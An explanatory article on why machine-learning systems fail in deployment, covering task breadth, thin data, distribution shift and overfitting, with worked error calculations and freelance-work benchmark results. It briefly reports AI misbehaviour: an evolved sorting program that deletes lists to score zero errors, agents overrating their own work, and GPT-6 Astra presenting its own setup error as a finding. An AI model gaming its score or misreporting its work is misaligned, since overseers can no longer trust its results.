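# Why machine-learning systems fail on real-world problems: broad tasks, thin data, misleading inputs and unrepresentative training

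## What does it mean for a learning system to fail on a real problem?

In machine learning, people supply examples and a fitting procedure derives a computer program's rules from them. The resulting program is called a *model*. Models transcribe speech, flag fraudulent payments, look for disease in medical scans and help steer cars. Many have performed well during development but much worse in *deployment*, when they were used on the real cases they were built for.

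The causes fall into four rough kinds: the task is too broad, the examples are too few, the data or the inputs mislead the model, or training was simpler than real use or different from it in other ways. These causes tend to take effect at different stages between the first training example and the finished job, so it helps to begin with what happens at each stage.

### How a model learns from examples

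An ordinary program, unlike a machine-learning system, follows rules that a programmer wrote. In her popular book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019), Janelle Shane illustrates the difference with knock-knock jokes. To write a joke program by hand, she would work out the joke's formula, leave slots for the name and the punchline, and type in lists for the computer to combine. The computer would then tell exactly the jokes her rules allow.

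To train a model instead, Shane gave it a file of existing jokes and no rules. The model started by producing random characters. After each round of guesses, the training procedure compared the output with the real jokes and slightly adjusted the model's internal numbers to bring the next guesses closer. Strings of k's and spaces were sometimes right, so for a time the model produced little else. Within minutes it had learned the two opening lines, which fit the jokes in the file very well, but actual words took far longer. For a while nearly every punchline was a long run of o's, copied from one joke about a cow with no lips, and many of the better jokes that followed were partly copied from the file. The model did produce one original pun, which Shane credits more to luck than to understanding, given how small the file was.

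The models of 2026 are far larger than her tiny network and write fluent prose, but they still learn by guessing, comparing and adjusting. The joke model's behaviour shows that this procedure favours any rule that lowers the error on the examples, including rules that a person would think beside the point. Repeating the examples is a good way to lower that error.

A little notation makes the difficulty precise. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input and $y$ for the right answer, and let the loss $\ell$ be 1 when the model gets a case wrong and 0 when it gets it right. On $n$ training examples the model's error rate is

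$$\hat{R}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Training pushes this number down, usually by way of a smoother stand-in for the loss. What the developer cares about is the error rate over every case that the source could produce:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

Here $p$ is the *distribution*, which gives how often each kind of case (an input with its right answer) occurs in that source. Nobody can compute $R$, because that would require having all the cases. So the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes training as lowering the average over the training data in the hope of lowering the expectation too. *Generalisation* is doing well on cases outside the training data, and the *generalisation gap* is the difference between $R$ and $\hat{R}_n$.

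### What a held-out test can predict

A model can score well on its training data by copying, so its error there is a poor guide to how it will perform on other data. The usual remedy is a *held-out test*. Raschka's *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes the procedure. The developer sets some of the examples aside, picks a learning algorithm and its settings, fits the model to the remaining examples, and only then scores it on the ones set aside. Because the model was not fitted to those examples, copying does not improve its score, and the score is a relatively unbiased estimate of $R$.

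Test error is only an estimate of true error. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that treating the two as the same hides noise in the test set, reuse of the test data, and distribution shift. If the true error is 5%, the measured error will typically be off by about 2 percentage points on 100 test cases and about 0.2 points on 10,000. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the method relies on the hope that the test set acts as a fresh sample. Developers who repeatedly adjust a model after checking it on the same test set lose the statistical guarantee.

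*Distribution shift*, a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the cases met in deployment, is the serious one here, because a bigger test set does nothing about it. Andrew Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for engineers, imagines a speech recogniser whose training recordings mostly have a quiet background and whose users mostly speak in cars. Put some invented numbers on that. Suppose the recogniser gets 2% of quiet clips wrong and 32% of car clips. If the developer's recordings are 90% quiet and 10% from cars, the held-out test gives

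$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 32\% = 5\%.$$

If the users' clips are 40% quiet and 60% from cars, deployment gives

$$0.4 \times 2\% + 0.6 \times 32\% = 20\%.$$

Both lines use the same model, with the same accuracy on each kind of clip, and differ only in the mix of clips. A test on ten million held-out clips from the developer's own source would still give 5%, with great precision.

The right answers can change as well as the mix of cases. In Ng's example, a house of a given size costs far more in New York than in Detroit, so a model trained on Detroit sales would misprice New York houses even if the two cities had identical houses. Many mathematical guarantees don't help with either kind of shift, because they cover only new cases from the training distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), a monograph on such guarantees, limits itself to that situation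 at the outset. A held-out score predicts performance in deployment when the deployment cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. Otherwise the score may still be close, but the method doesn't ensure that it will be.

### The four kinds of failure

One case of each will do for now.

- The task is too broad. Engineers at Nvidia trained an image generator, StyleGAN, once on tightly cropped human faces and once on cats in every pose and setting. The faces were passable. The cats had trouble with the number and position of their legs, as Shane recounted in a talk that the finance firm G-Research published as *The Distinguished Speaker Series with Janelle Shane* (2023).
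- The examples are too few. Ng describes a car detector that learns from 100,000 computer-generated pictures, all of them showing the same 20 car designs from a video game. It has plenty of pictures and hardly any cars, and it will do badly on other designs.
- The data or the inputs mislead. Shane found that a Microsoft image-captioning product reported sheep in green landscapes that had no sheep in them. She guessed that most of the sheep in its training pictures had stood in fields of that sort.
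- Training was simpler than, or unlike, the conditions of use. In a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla's driver-assistance system failed to brake for a truck crossing in front of the car. Shane (2019), in *Many of us thought we’d be riding around in AI-driven cars*, cites an analysis by Mobileye, which had designed the collision-avoidance system: its training had covered only rear-end collisions, so it could recognise trucks from behind and not from the side.

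A similar list appears in a reader's online notes on Shane's popular book about AI, *You look like a thing and I love you*. Under the book's fourth chapter, the notes give five circumstances in which AI works badly: the problem is too broad, there is not enough data, the data confuses it, it trained for a much simpler task, or the training situation did not represent the real world. Merging the last two gives the four kinds of failure discussed here. Because the notes condense and reword the book, they are evidence that it covers these problems but only weak evidence that Shane listed them this way. The list printed in her first chapter is different. Its "four signs of AI doom" are a problem that is too hard, a problem that is not what its designers thought it was, sneaky shortcuts, and flawed data. She adds that the first three are most often evidence of trouble with the data, which suggests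 that the categories in any such list will overlap.

### Where the errors enter

A bit of bookkeeping connects the kinds of failure to things that a developer can measure. Let $A$ be the model's error rate on its training data, $B$ its error rate on new examples from the same source, $C$ its error rate on deployment cases scored in the same way, and $D$ the rate at which the system fails the actual job. Then

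$$D = A + (B - A) + (C - B) + (D - C).$$

This holds for any four numbers, since everything on the right cancels except $D$. It has no empirical content, but we can use it to see at which step a failure occurs.

Suppose the same speech recogniser is used in a navigation system. A driver speaks an address, the model transcribes it, and the car sets a route. In this example, the four rates are 2%, 5%, 20% and 30%.

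| What the developer measures | Rate | Added at this step | Kind of failure it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$: wrong transcripts, training clips | 2% | 2 points | Task too broad or too hard |
| $B$: wrong transcripts, new clips from the same source | 5% | 3 points | Thin data |
| $C$: wrong transcripts, clips from drivers' cars | 20% | 15 points | Shortcuts, confusing inputs or distribution shift |
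| $D$: routes to the wrong place | 30% | 10 points | Simplified training |

Getting people to where they meant to go is harder than transcribing clean clips, so a developer who stops at the held-out test sees 5% and misses the other 25 points. Collecting more clips from the old source targets the 3 points of $B - A$, which is a poor use of money when $C - B$ is 15 points. The 10 points of $D - C$ come from trips on which the transcript was right but the car still went to the wrong place, for example because the city has two streets with the same name or because the driver changed his mind mid-sentence.

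Ng's diagnostic method is the closest precedent, and it covers $A$, $B$ and $C$. He uses the example of a cat detector. If its error is 1% on the training set, 1.5% on unseen examples from the same distribution and 10% on the images that matter, it has what he calls data mismatch. If the three errors are 1%, 5% and 5%, the problem is high variance, his term for failing to generalise within one source. If they are 10%, 11% and 20%, the detector does badly even on its own training set and also has data mismatch. To get the middle number, the developer holds back part of the training source as a separate set. Without that set, the developer of the first detector would know only that error rose from 1% to 10%, and could not tell whether to look for more data or for different data. Ng has no equivalent of $D$, since the systems in his examples only have to produce correct labels.

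The terms match the kinds of failure only loosely, starting with $A$. A high training error can mean that the task is too broad, but it can also mean that nobody could do better, because the labels are noisy or the input lacks the necessary information. Ng therefore compares $A$ with human performance. People recognise cats almost perfectly, so a 10% error on cats is avoidable. $A$ also depends on the model as well as the task. *Mathematics of Data Science* describes models too rigid to express the true pattern, even with infinite data.

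In the opposite case, a flexible model can memorise the training data of a very broad task and bring $A$ close to zero. The examples still cover only a small part of the task, so the errors appear in $B - A$ and seem to come from thin data. In a sense they do, since a narrower task would have needed fewer examples. A low $A$ therefore doesn't prove that the task was narrow enough.

A test can also fail to reveal thin data. If some of the 100,000 pictures of 20 car designs are held back as a test, the detector will probably do well on them, because they show the same 20 designs as the training pictures. $B$ stays close to $A$, and the shortage appears only in $C$, when the detector is used on other designs.

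The truck crash is a failure in which training was unlike the conditions of use, but which term of the sum it counts toward depends on how the developer scores deployment. If the deployment cases for $C$ include trucks from the side, the error counts toward $C - B$. If the developer scores only the warning of rear-end collisions, $C$ includes no such trucks, and the crash counts toward $D - C$ as a surprise.

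The terms can also be negative. A map search may find the right house despite a misspelt street name in the transcript, so a $D - C$ of 10 points could be 14 points of new failures less 4 points of transcription errors that the search corrected. The subtraction is only meaningful if $C$ and $D$ count the same unit, here one spoken address and one trip. With the four measured numbers, the developer can still identify the step at which the errors came in, but then has to look at individual errors to find out why.

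### Failures of other sorts

Some problems with AI systems come from misuse rather than a failure to learn the task. In misuse, a person uses a working system for a bad purpose or relies on it where no sensible person would. Shane's 2023 talk includes a case that involves both kinds of problem, in which language models wrote books on mushroom foraging that said one can identify a mushroom by its taste. The false advice is a failure of the model, but a person put the books on sale without checking them.

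Ordinary software and design faults are also confused with learning failures, and one accident can involve both. In Shane's account of a fatal self-driving crash in March 2018, the car's model classified a pedestrian first as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and recognised her as a pedestrian with only 1.3 seconds left for braking. The misclassification was a learning failure, but the car's emergency braking was also off. The design relied on a backup driver to respond in an emergency, yet the system had no way to alert that driver, a fault that more training data could not fix.

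Failures in which a system competently pursues a badly chosen goal are the hardest to distinguish from the four kinds. MITRE, an American research organisation, puts them under the heading "You Told Me to Do This". In one of Shane's examples, a research group evolved a program to sort lists of numbers and scored it by how few sorting errors it left. The program deleted the list, leaving no sorting errors. Its $A$, $B$ and $C$ are all zero and its $D$ is 100%, so the entire failure is in $D - C$, where failures from simplified training also appear. More realistic training helps with simplified training but not with a badly chosen goal. A speech recogniser that practises on ambiguous addresses gets more drivers home, but a sorter that practises on longer lists will still delete them until someone changes the score.

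Failures in hiring software are harder to classify. As Shane observes, a model that learns from past decisions favours candidates who most resemble the people managers liked before, rather than the best candidates. Physics World (2020), reviewing her book, notes that such a model may improve its score by rejecting CVs that mention women's colleges. This could be called misleading data or a bad goal, and each description is partly right. But if the managers themselves choose badly, even a model that perfectly predicted their choice for every future applicant would fail the employer, and in that case the fault lies in the goal.

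## When is a task too broad?

*Task breadth* is the variety of situations, skills and unstated requirements that a task covers. Shane's popular book illustrates it by contrasting chess with laundry. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but robots still struggled to fold clothes when she was writing more than twenty years later.

Folding laundry is a broader task than playing chess. A chessboard has 64 squares and six kinds of piece, the program knows the exact position, and the rules determine who has won. A laundry robot may find a shirt crumpled into any number of shapes and half hidden under a towel. It needs separate skills to recognise the garment, find an edge, grip it, fold it and stack it. Its owner also expects it to set aside a damp sock or a torn sleeve without being told.

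Robots have improved since. *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that robots can now do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, but mostly in limited settings. Warehouse jobs are among the most exposed to automation by robots. Robots can do little of the work in nursing or general repair, even in highly controlled environments. A warehouse owner can standardise the shelves and boxes, but a repairer has to work on whatever is broken.

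### How the cases multiply

If ten yes-or-no conditions might affect how to handle a garment, such as whether it is wet, inside out or buttoned, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations. Each added condition doubles the number, so twenty conditions give 1,048,576. A developer who spreads 10,000 training examples evenly gets about ten per combination with ten conditions, but covers fewer than 1% of the combinations with twenty. Real examples are rarely spread evenly, which leaves some combinations with even less data.

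This is the worst case, though. The breadth of a task depends less on the number of conditions than on how many of them interact. If each condition has its own separate effect, a model has only eleven numbers to learn: a baseline and ten effects. Letting every pair of conditions interact adds 45 more, for a total of 56. The model has 1,024 separate lessons to learn only if every combination needs its own answer. A robot that knows to turn a shirt the right way out and to dry a wet one can cope with a shirt that is both wet and inside out. Wet wool is harder, because the usual way of drying things would ruin it.

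The breadth of a task depends not only on how many situations it includes but also on how much a lesson from one situation helps in the next. Chess has far more possible positions than anyone could list, yet it is a narrow task because the same few rules of movement apply in every position, and a program can practise against itself for millions of games, with an exact result each time.

StyleGAN, Nvidia's image generator, had this kind of trouble with cats. It drew passable human faces but put cats' legs in the wrong places. In tightly cropped photographs of faces, the eyes, nose and mouth appear in nearly the same places every time, so a generator can do fairly well by learning what belongs in each part of the picture. A cat's leg can be almost anywhere in the frame, or hidden behind the cat, depending on how the pose, camera angle and crop interact. Shane's comparison is useful because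 the generator was the same for both subjects, but it isn't a controlled experiment, since the two sets of photographs differed in more than the variety of poses.

### Errors over many steps

Broad tasks often take many steps, and even a small error rate per step can then do a lot of damage. Suppose a job has $n$ steps, the system gets each one right with probability $r$, the errors are independent, and a single error ruins the job. To find the chance of success, multiply the chances for the separate steps:

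$$P(\text{success}) = r \times r \times \cdots \times r = r^n.$$

With 99% reliability per step, the chance of finishing a 100-step job is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the system fails at nearly two jobs out of three. With 99.9% reliability, the chance rises to $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$. If the error rate per step, $\varepsilon = 1 - r$, is small, then $r^n \approx e^{-n\varepsilon}$, so the chance of finishing a job of $n$ steps depends on $n\varepsilon$, the expected number of errors. The system has an even chance of finishing a job of about $0.69/\varepsilon$ steps, which is 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 693 at 0.1%. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth therefore lets the system finish jobs about ten times longer with the same chance of success.

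People often quote this calculation as a reason to expect AI systems to fail at long jobs. It depends on the strong assumptions that errors are independent and that the system never recovers from them, and the answer changes a great deal without them. In every row below, the system gets 1% of steps wrong on average in a 100-step job.

| How the errors fall | Jobs that end with no uncorrected error |
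|---|---|
| Independently, with no repair | 37% |
| All in one job out of ten, with no repair | 90% |
| Exactly one in every job, with no repair | 0% |
| Independently, and the system repairs half | 61% |
| Independently, and the system repairs nine in ten | 90% |

In the second row, nine jobs in ten go perfectly, and in the tenth the system gets 10% of steps wrong and almost certainly fails. Errors often cluster like this, since a system that can't read a client's file format will go wrong at every step that uses the file. When reliability varies from job to job but errors are otherwise independent, the average of $r^n$ is never lower than the $n$th power of the average $r$, so the simple formula underestimates the chance of success. But it can also overestimate that chance if a developer measures reliability on separate steps, each with a correct starting point, because this misses the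 errors that come from building on an earlier mistake.

For recovery, let $c$ be the share of errors that the system catches and repairs in time. The chance of success becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1 - \varepsilon(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

Catching nine errors in ten therefore helps as much as making every step ten times more reliable. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, offers some practical support for this. It describes tests on freelance work of AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. The Center found that the agents rated their own work too highly. It added a second agent to review each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised the work until the reviewer had no more complaints or the budget ran out. The Center reports that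 this improved results but doesn't say by how much.

Some long tasks also leave room for mistakes. Slay the Spire is a strategy video game in which a player builds a deck of cards through a long series of choices. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98%. If a run took 500 decisions and any bad one were fatal, winning 98% of runs would require an error rate of about 1 in 25,000. More likely, a player can survive many poor choices. At the hardest difficulty, which presumably forgives less, the best model won 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. Although a run is long, its fixed rules make the task much narrower than most office jobs of the same length.

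### Facebook's assistant M

In August 2015 Facebook began testing M, an assistant in its Messenger app, with a small group of users in California. They could type a request for almost anything, such as a restaurant booking, a present for a friend or a travel plan. Facebook had people supervise the software and finish the requests it couldn't handle, and hoped the software would learn from their work and take over more of it.

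Facebook closed M in January 2018. That month, Griffith and Simonite reported in *Wired* that M had never automated more than 30% of requests, according to an estimate by someone familiar with the project.

Breadth could easily cause this. When a person books a table, the software gets an example it can use for other users who want the same thing. But it learns very little from that example about arranging a wedding, which a user could also request. Each new kind of request required its own skills and involved its own unstated preferences. Facebook kept a much narrower feature, M Suggestions, which looked for a few set situations in a chat and offered, for example, to send a payment when friends discussed money.

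The 30% figure for M is one person's estimate, and it doesn't show which requests needed a human. Language models were also far weaker in 2015 than in 2026, so we can't tell whether M failed because its task was too broad or because its software was too weak. Giving current systems a wide range of real jobs and counting how many they finish helps separate these explanations.

### The Remote Labor Index

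Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did this with 240 freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index*. The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork. They bought samples of the freelancers' past work, added some from elsewhere, and filtered the collection heavily. The remaining projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. The projects took the professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and were worth about $144,000 in total.

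Each project has a written brief, the input files, and the finished work that a professional delivered. An agent gets the brief, the input files, and a list of file formats that the human evaluators can open. The evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Center also tried an automated judge, but it accepted far too much work.

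The researchers first scored the work against a detailed checklist for each project. They dropped this method because a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. This is direct evidence of unstated requirements, because the brief and files contained enough information for a professional to do the job, yet the researchers could not list everything that made the work acceptable, even with the finished work in front of them.

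Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the results page of Scale AI's research arm, sorts the failures of the agents tested around the launch:

- 45.6% involved poor quality, including work that looked childish or amateur.
- 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as truncated videos or missing files.
- 17.6% involved technical trouble, such as corrupt or empty files or the wrong format.
- 14.8% involved inconsistency, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

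The shares add up to 113.7%, so some projects must fall under more than one heading. They also describe the faults in the results without explaining their causes. An incomplete video could result from a missing skill, an uncaught error halfway through, or the $30 limit on spending per project in the first tests. Poor quality, the largest category, seems best explained by unstated requirements, since few clients think to specify that the work shouldn't look childish. The successes clustered in audio work, report writing, data retrieval and image generation, an area in which StyleGAN had earlier produced flawed images of cats.

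In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16%. The last column below converts these percentages into whole projects, which are easier to judge.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, best at the launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
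| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5 has two published completion rates, 16.1% and 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the first, which covers only the 218 of 240 projects that evaluators had judged when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. Both 16.1% of 218 and 14.6% of 240 correspond to 35 successes. The Center's later figure of 15.8% fits 38 successes out of 240, so evaluators most likely went on to judge the missing projects and passed three more. These counts are inferred from the percentages, but the two published rates don't conflict in any case. Scale Labs' ranking puts Fable 5 first and has no result for later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

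Scale Labs gives no confidence interval. If we treat the 240 projects as a random sample of such work, the margin of error on 38 successes is roughly 5 percentage points either way, so the rise from 6 successes to 38 is far too large to be chance. Among the early agents, by contrast, a gap of 0.4 points was a difference of one project. Better models aren't the only reason for the rise. The newer tests gave agents a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, the reviewing agent, up to 24 hours, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page labels the benchmark "Not enough info". Outsiders can't easily check the benchmark, because the developers keep 230 of the projects private to stop future models from training on them.

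The reported agreement between evaluators is 94.4%, but agreement can be this high by chance when nearly all the work fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. A better check would be how often evaluators agree on the few projects that pass.

### Long is not the same as broad

The Center found that each model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time people needed for a project increased. If errors simply piled up over the course of a job, the success rate should have fallen. The models couldn't do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they took only minutes to do some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

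How long a task takes a person is separate from how broad it is. A professional may need thirty hours for a job because it involves drawing many similar objects by hand, but a program that can draw one can draw them all. Playtesting a game for half an hour is a broader task, because it requires watching, reacting, controlling the game and noticing what a player would find annoying. Human hours also don't measure how many steps a model takes, so the $n$ in the compounding formula may be small for a job that takes a person all week.

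The finding is easy to overstate, though. Even Fable 5 had only 38 successes, which leaves few in each group when they are sorted by project length. Longer projects may also have been more often of a kind that models do well, which could hide a decline within each kind of work. The Center accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI in particular fields such as coding. Its data are evidence against using human hours to predict success across very different sorts of work.

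### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Unlike freelance projects, much of the work inside an organisation doesn't come with a brief that a stranger can follow. Epoch AI tested models on this kind of work, using its own as the example. Anson Ho, a researcher there, had first tried this alone in *how close is ai to taking my job*. The AI failed all of his tasks, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

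In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart write that each model received about as much context as a new employee would, plus a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

For each task in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch listed the requirements on which it would judge an employee's work and scored each model by the share it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

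The compounding formula helps explain how a model can meet two-thirds of the requirements without completing any task. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten about 1.3% of the time. Even at 93% per requirement, it would complete just under half of such tasks. Real requirements are not independent and some are much harder than others, so Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation.

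The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Given many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked to design a new one, Fable 5.1 crammed so much into the chart that it was hard to read, while Epoch's own designer produced a simple one. GPT-6 Astra made a worse mistake in a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then reported those failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. An early error like this can spoil later steps even when they are done competently, as Astra's analysis may have been.

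Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, met its "employee standard". Under the October scoring, work met this standard if Epoch would accept it from a member of staff without sending it back. A model could therefore meet it without matching the best employee or doing the whole of anyone's job.

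A result of "none" can hide a lot of progress, because a model that improves from 65% to 95% on every task still meets the standard on none. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once models can do them, the test will always consist of tasks that models fail. The tests are good evidence that particular tasks were still too broad in late 2026, but weaker evidence of how long they will remain too broad.

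### Will breadth remain a limit?

Shane's examples come from a time when developers usually trained a separate model for each task, which made the advice to keep tasks narrow hard to dispute. General-purpose models change the argument because they learn from many tasks at once and can apply what they learned to new ones. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes an announcement in which Anthropic says its general-purpose model Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically to control robots on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. The result is self-reported and comes from a simulation, but one would expect the opposite if narrow systems always had the advantage.

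Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried the same model before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls it "almost" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He still finds that it falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. He thinks simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main reason, which makes the remaining gaps harder to describe.

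Others put more weight on the gap between ability in tests and useful work. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports on a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, in which agents completed only about a quarter of assignments from working professionals. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, in his conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and that factors other than capability matter when people use AI. If he is right, models could become general enough to handle broad tasks and still leave a lot of work to people.

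The two sides disagree mainly about whether further progress will remove the remaining failures. On computer work, the record since 2025 favours the optimists. The rise from 6 freelance projects to 38 in under a year is evidence against a fixed limit, even allowing for better tools and bigger budgets. Progress on physical work has been much slower. Anthropic estimates that in each of the past 50 years, robots became able to do about 2% of the physical work they could not do before. At that pace, they would need about 34 years to take on half of what remains, although results like Fable 5.2's give reason to doubt that the pace will stay the same.

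Unstated requirements seem to be the hardest part of broad tasks to deal with, because a model can't reliably infer a preference that appears in neither the brief nor its training data. A person would ask. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, and Epoch allowed no human help, so neither test measures whether a model can identify what to ask. One good question might prevent some of the failures they record, but only if the model detected that it needed to ask, and Astra, with 22% of its runs coming back empty, did not.

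## How much data is enough, and what goes wrong with too little?

The broader a task, the more examples a model needs to learn it. No fixed number is enough, because even a huge dataset can contain very few examples of the cases on which the model later fails. Data is *thin* when it has too few examples, overall or of a particular kind of case, for the model to learn the pattern that matters.

### Overfitting

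With few examples, a useless rule can look perfect by luck. Suppose a developer has 10 labelled photographs of skin, some showing a disease, and a model can base its rule on any of 1,000 yes-or-no features unrelated to the disease, such as whether a particular pixel is dark. If each feature is effectively a coin toss, it has a 1 in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ chance of matching all 10 labels, so on average about one of the 1,000 will match perfectly. With 20 photographs, the expected number of perfect matches falls to about 0.001.

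*Overfitting* means learning accidents like these, so that the model does well on its training data and badly on new cases. An extreme form is memorisation, in which the model stores individual examples instead of a rule that covers them. But memorisation is necessary for facts that no rule predicts, such as people's birthdays.

Shane's joke generator overfitted, as its copied jokes and its cow punchline showed. According to the news site Inverse, it was trained on just 200 jokes. One odd joke has a lot of influence in a dataset that small. The cow joke probably had more influence than the others, because the network predicted text one letter at a time and a long run of one letter is easy to predict.

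In a later experiment, more data stopped the copying but didn't produce good jokes. For *Why did the neural network cross the road?*, a post on her blog AI Weirdness, Shane trained a network on more than 43,000 question-and-answer jokes. The joke about why six is afraid of seven appeared in the data about twenty times, in slightly different wordings, but the network still answered it with "Because he doesn't have a birthday?" Shane saw this as some good news, because the network clearly hadn't just memorised its data. But many of its jokes weren't even grammatical.

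This network had over 200 times as many examples as the earlier one and arguably did worse. Knock-knock jokes all follow one template, while question jokes come in many forms, so the second task was much broader. When Shane kept only the jokes about what you get when you cross one thing with another, the results improved "maybe a little". The two experiments may also have used different networks, so they don't isolate the effect of the data. Still, they show why a network can learn a joke's layout from 200 examples but not learn how to be funny from 43,000.

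### The learning curve

A *learning curve* shows how the error on new cases falls as the training set grows. Over a wide range it often follows a power law:

$$\text{error} = a\,n^{-b}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $a$ sets the height of the curve, and $b$ sets how steeply it falls. Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured such curves at Baidu in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They cut each dataset into random slices, each about twice as large as the last, found the best model size for each slice, and scored all the models on the same held-out examples. The last column below is calculated from their exponents.

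| Task | Measure | $b$ | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | Error rate | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Recognising speech | Error rate per character | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translating German to English | Error rate per word or word piece | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 | 36,000 times |

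In the two bottom rows, the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the text that came next. Halving it isn't the same as halving the number of mistakes, so you can't compare these rows directly with the others.

To get the last column, let $k$ be the factor by which the data must grow to halve the error. Then $a(kn)^{-b} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,n^{-b}$, so $k^{-b} = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and

$$k = 2^{1/b}.$$

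At $b = 0.3$, halving the error takes $2^{3.33} \approx 10$ times as much data. A speech recogniser that gets 20% of characters wrong after training on 10,000 clips would need about 100,000 clips to reach 10% and about a million to reach 5%.

The amount of data needed may be higher still, because some errors don't go away with more data. If the recordings are too noisy or the labels are wrong, the curve levels off at some floor $c$, and the error is $a\,n^{-b} + c$. Suppose 4 of the recogniser's 20 points of error would remain however much data it had. Getting from 20% to 10% then means cutting the other 16 points to 6, which takes about 26 times the data, and no number of clips will get the error below 4%. Hestness and colleagues expected real applications to have such a floor, but their own curves hadn't reached one.

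The power law also fails when there is very little data. The image classifiers had to choose among 1,000 kinds of object, and with fewer than about 25 pictures of each they did no better than guessing. A developer who compared training on 5,000 pictures in total with training on 10,000 would have seen almost no improvement and might have concluded that more pictures would not help.

Better model designs lowered $a$ in these experiments but did not change $b$. A design that cuts the error by a fifth does so at every dataset size, but halving the error again takes as much data as before. This is why *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), a follow-up that projected how much data each field would need to reach its accuracy target, found that language tasks needed the most. The exponents come from 2017 networks, each trained from scratch on one task, so they are not a sound basis for budgeting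 a project in 2026. The method is still useful, since a developer can train on an eighth, a quarter and a half of the data and see whether the error is still falling before paying for more.

### Why the total count misleads

All of this assumes that new examples resemble the old ones in kind and variety. When examples repeat each other, as in Ng's car detector, the effective $n$ is much closer to the number of car designs (20) than to the number of pictures (100,000).

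The total also misleads when the event of interest is rare. Suppose 1% of card payments are fraudulent, an example of what developers call *class imbalance*. A program that always answers "not fraud" is right on 99% of payments but catches no fraud. In her talk for G-Research, Shane said that models often settle on this strategy, especially early in training, when the job is to spot a rare event such as suspicious account activity. Training minimises the average error across all cases, and getting every fraud wrong adds just one percentage point to the error rate.

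Two other measures expose the useless program. *Precision* is the share of the system's alarms that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real events that it catches:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{all alarms}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{all real events}}.$$

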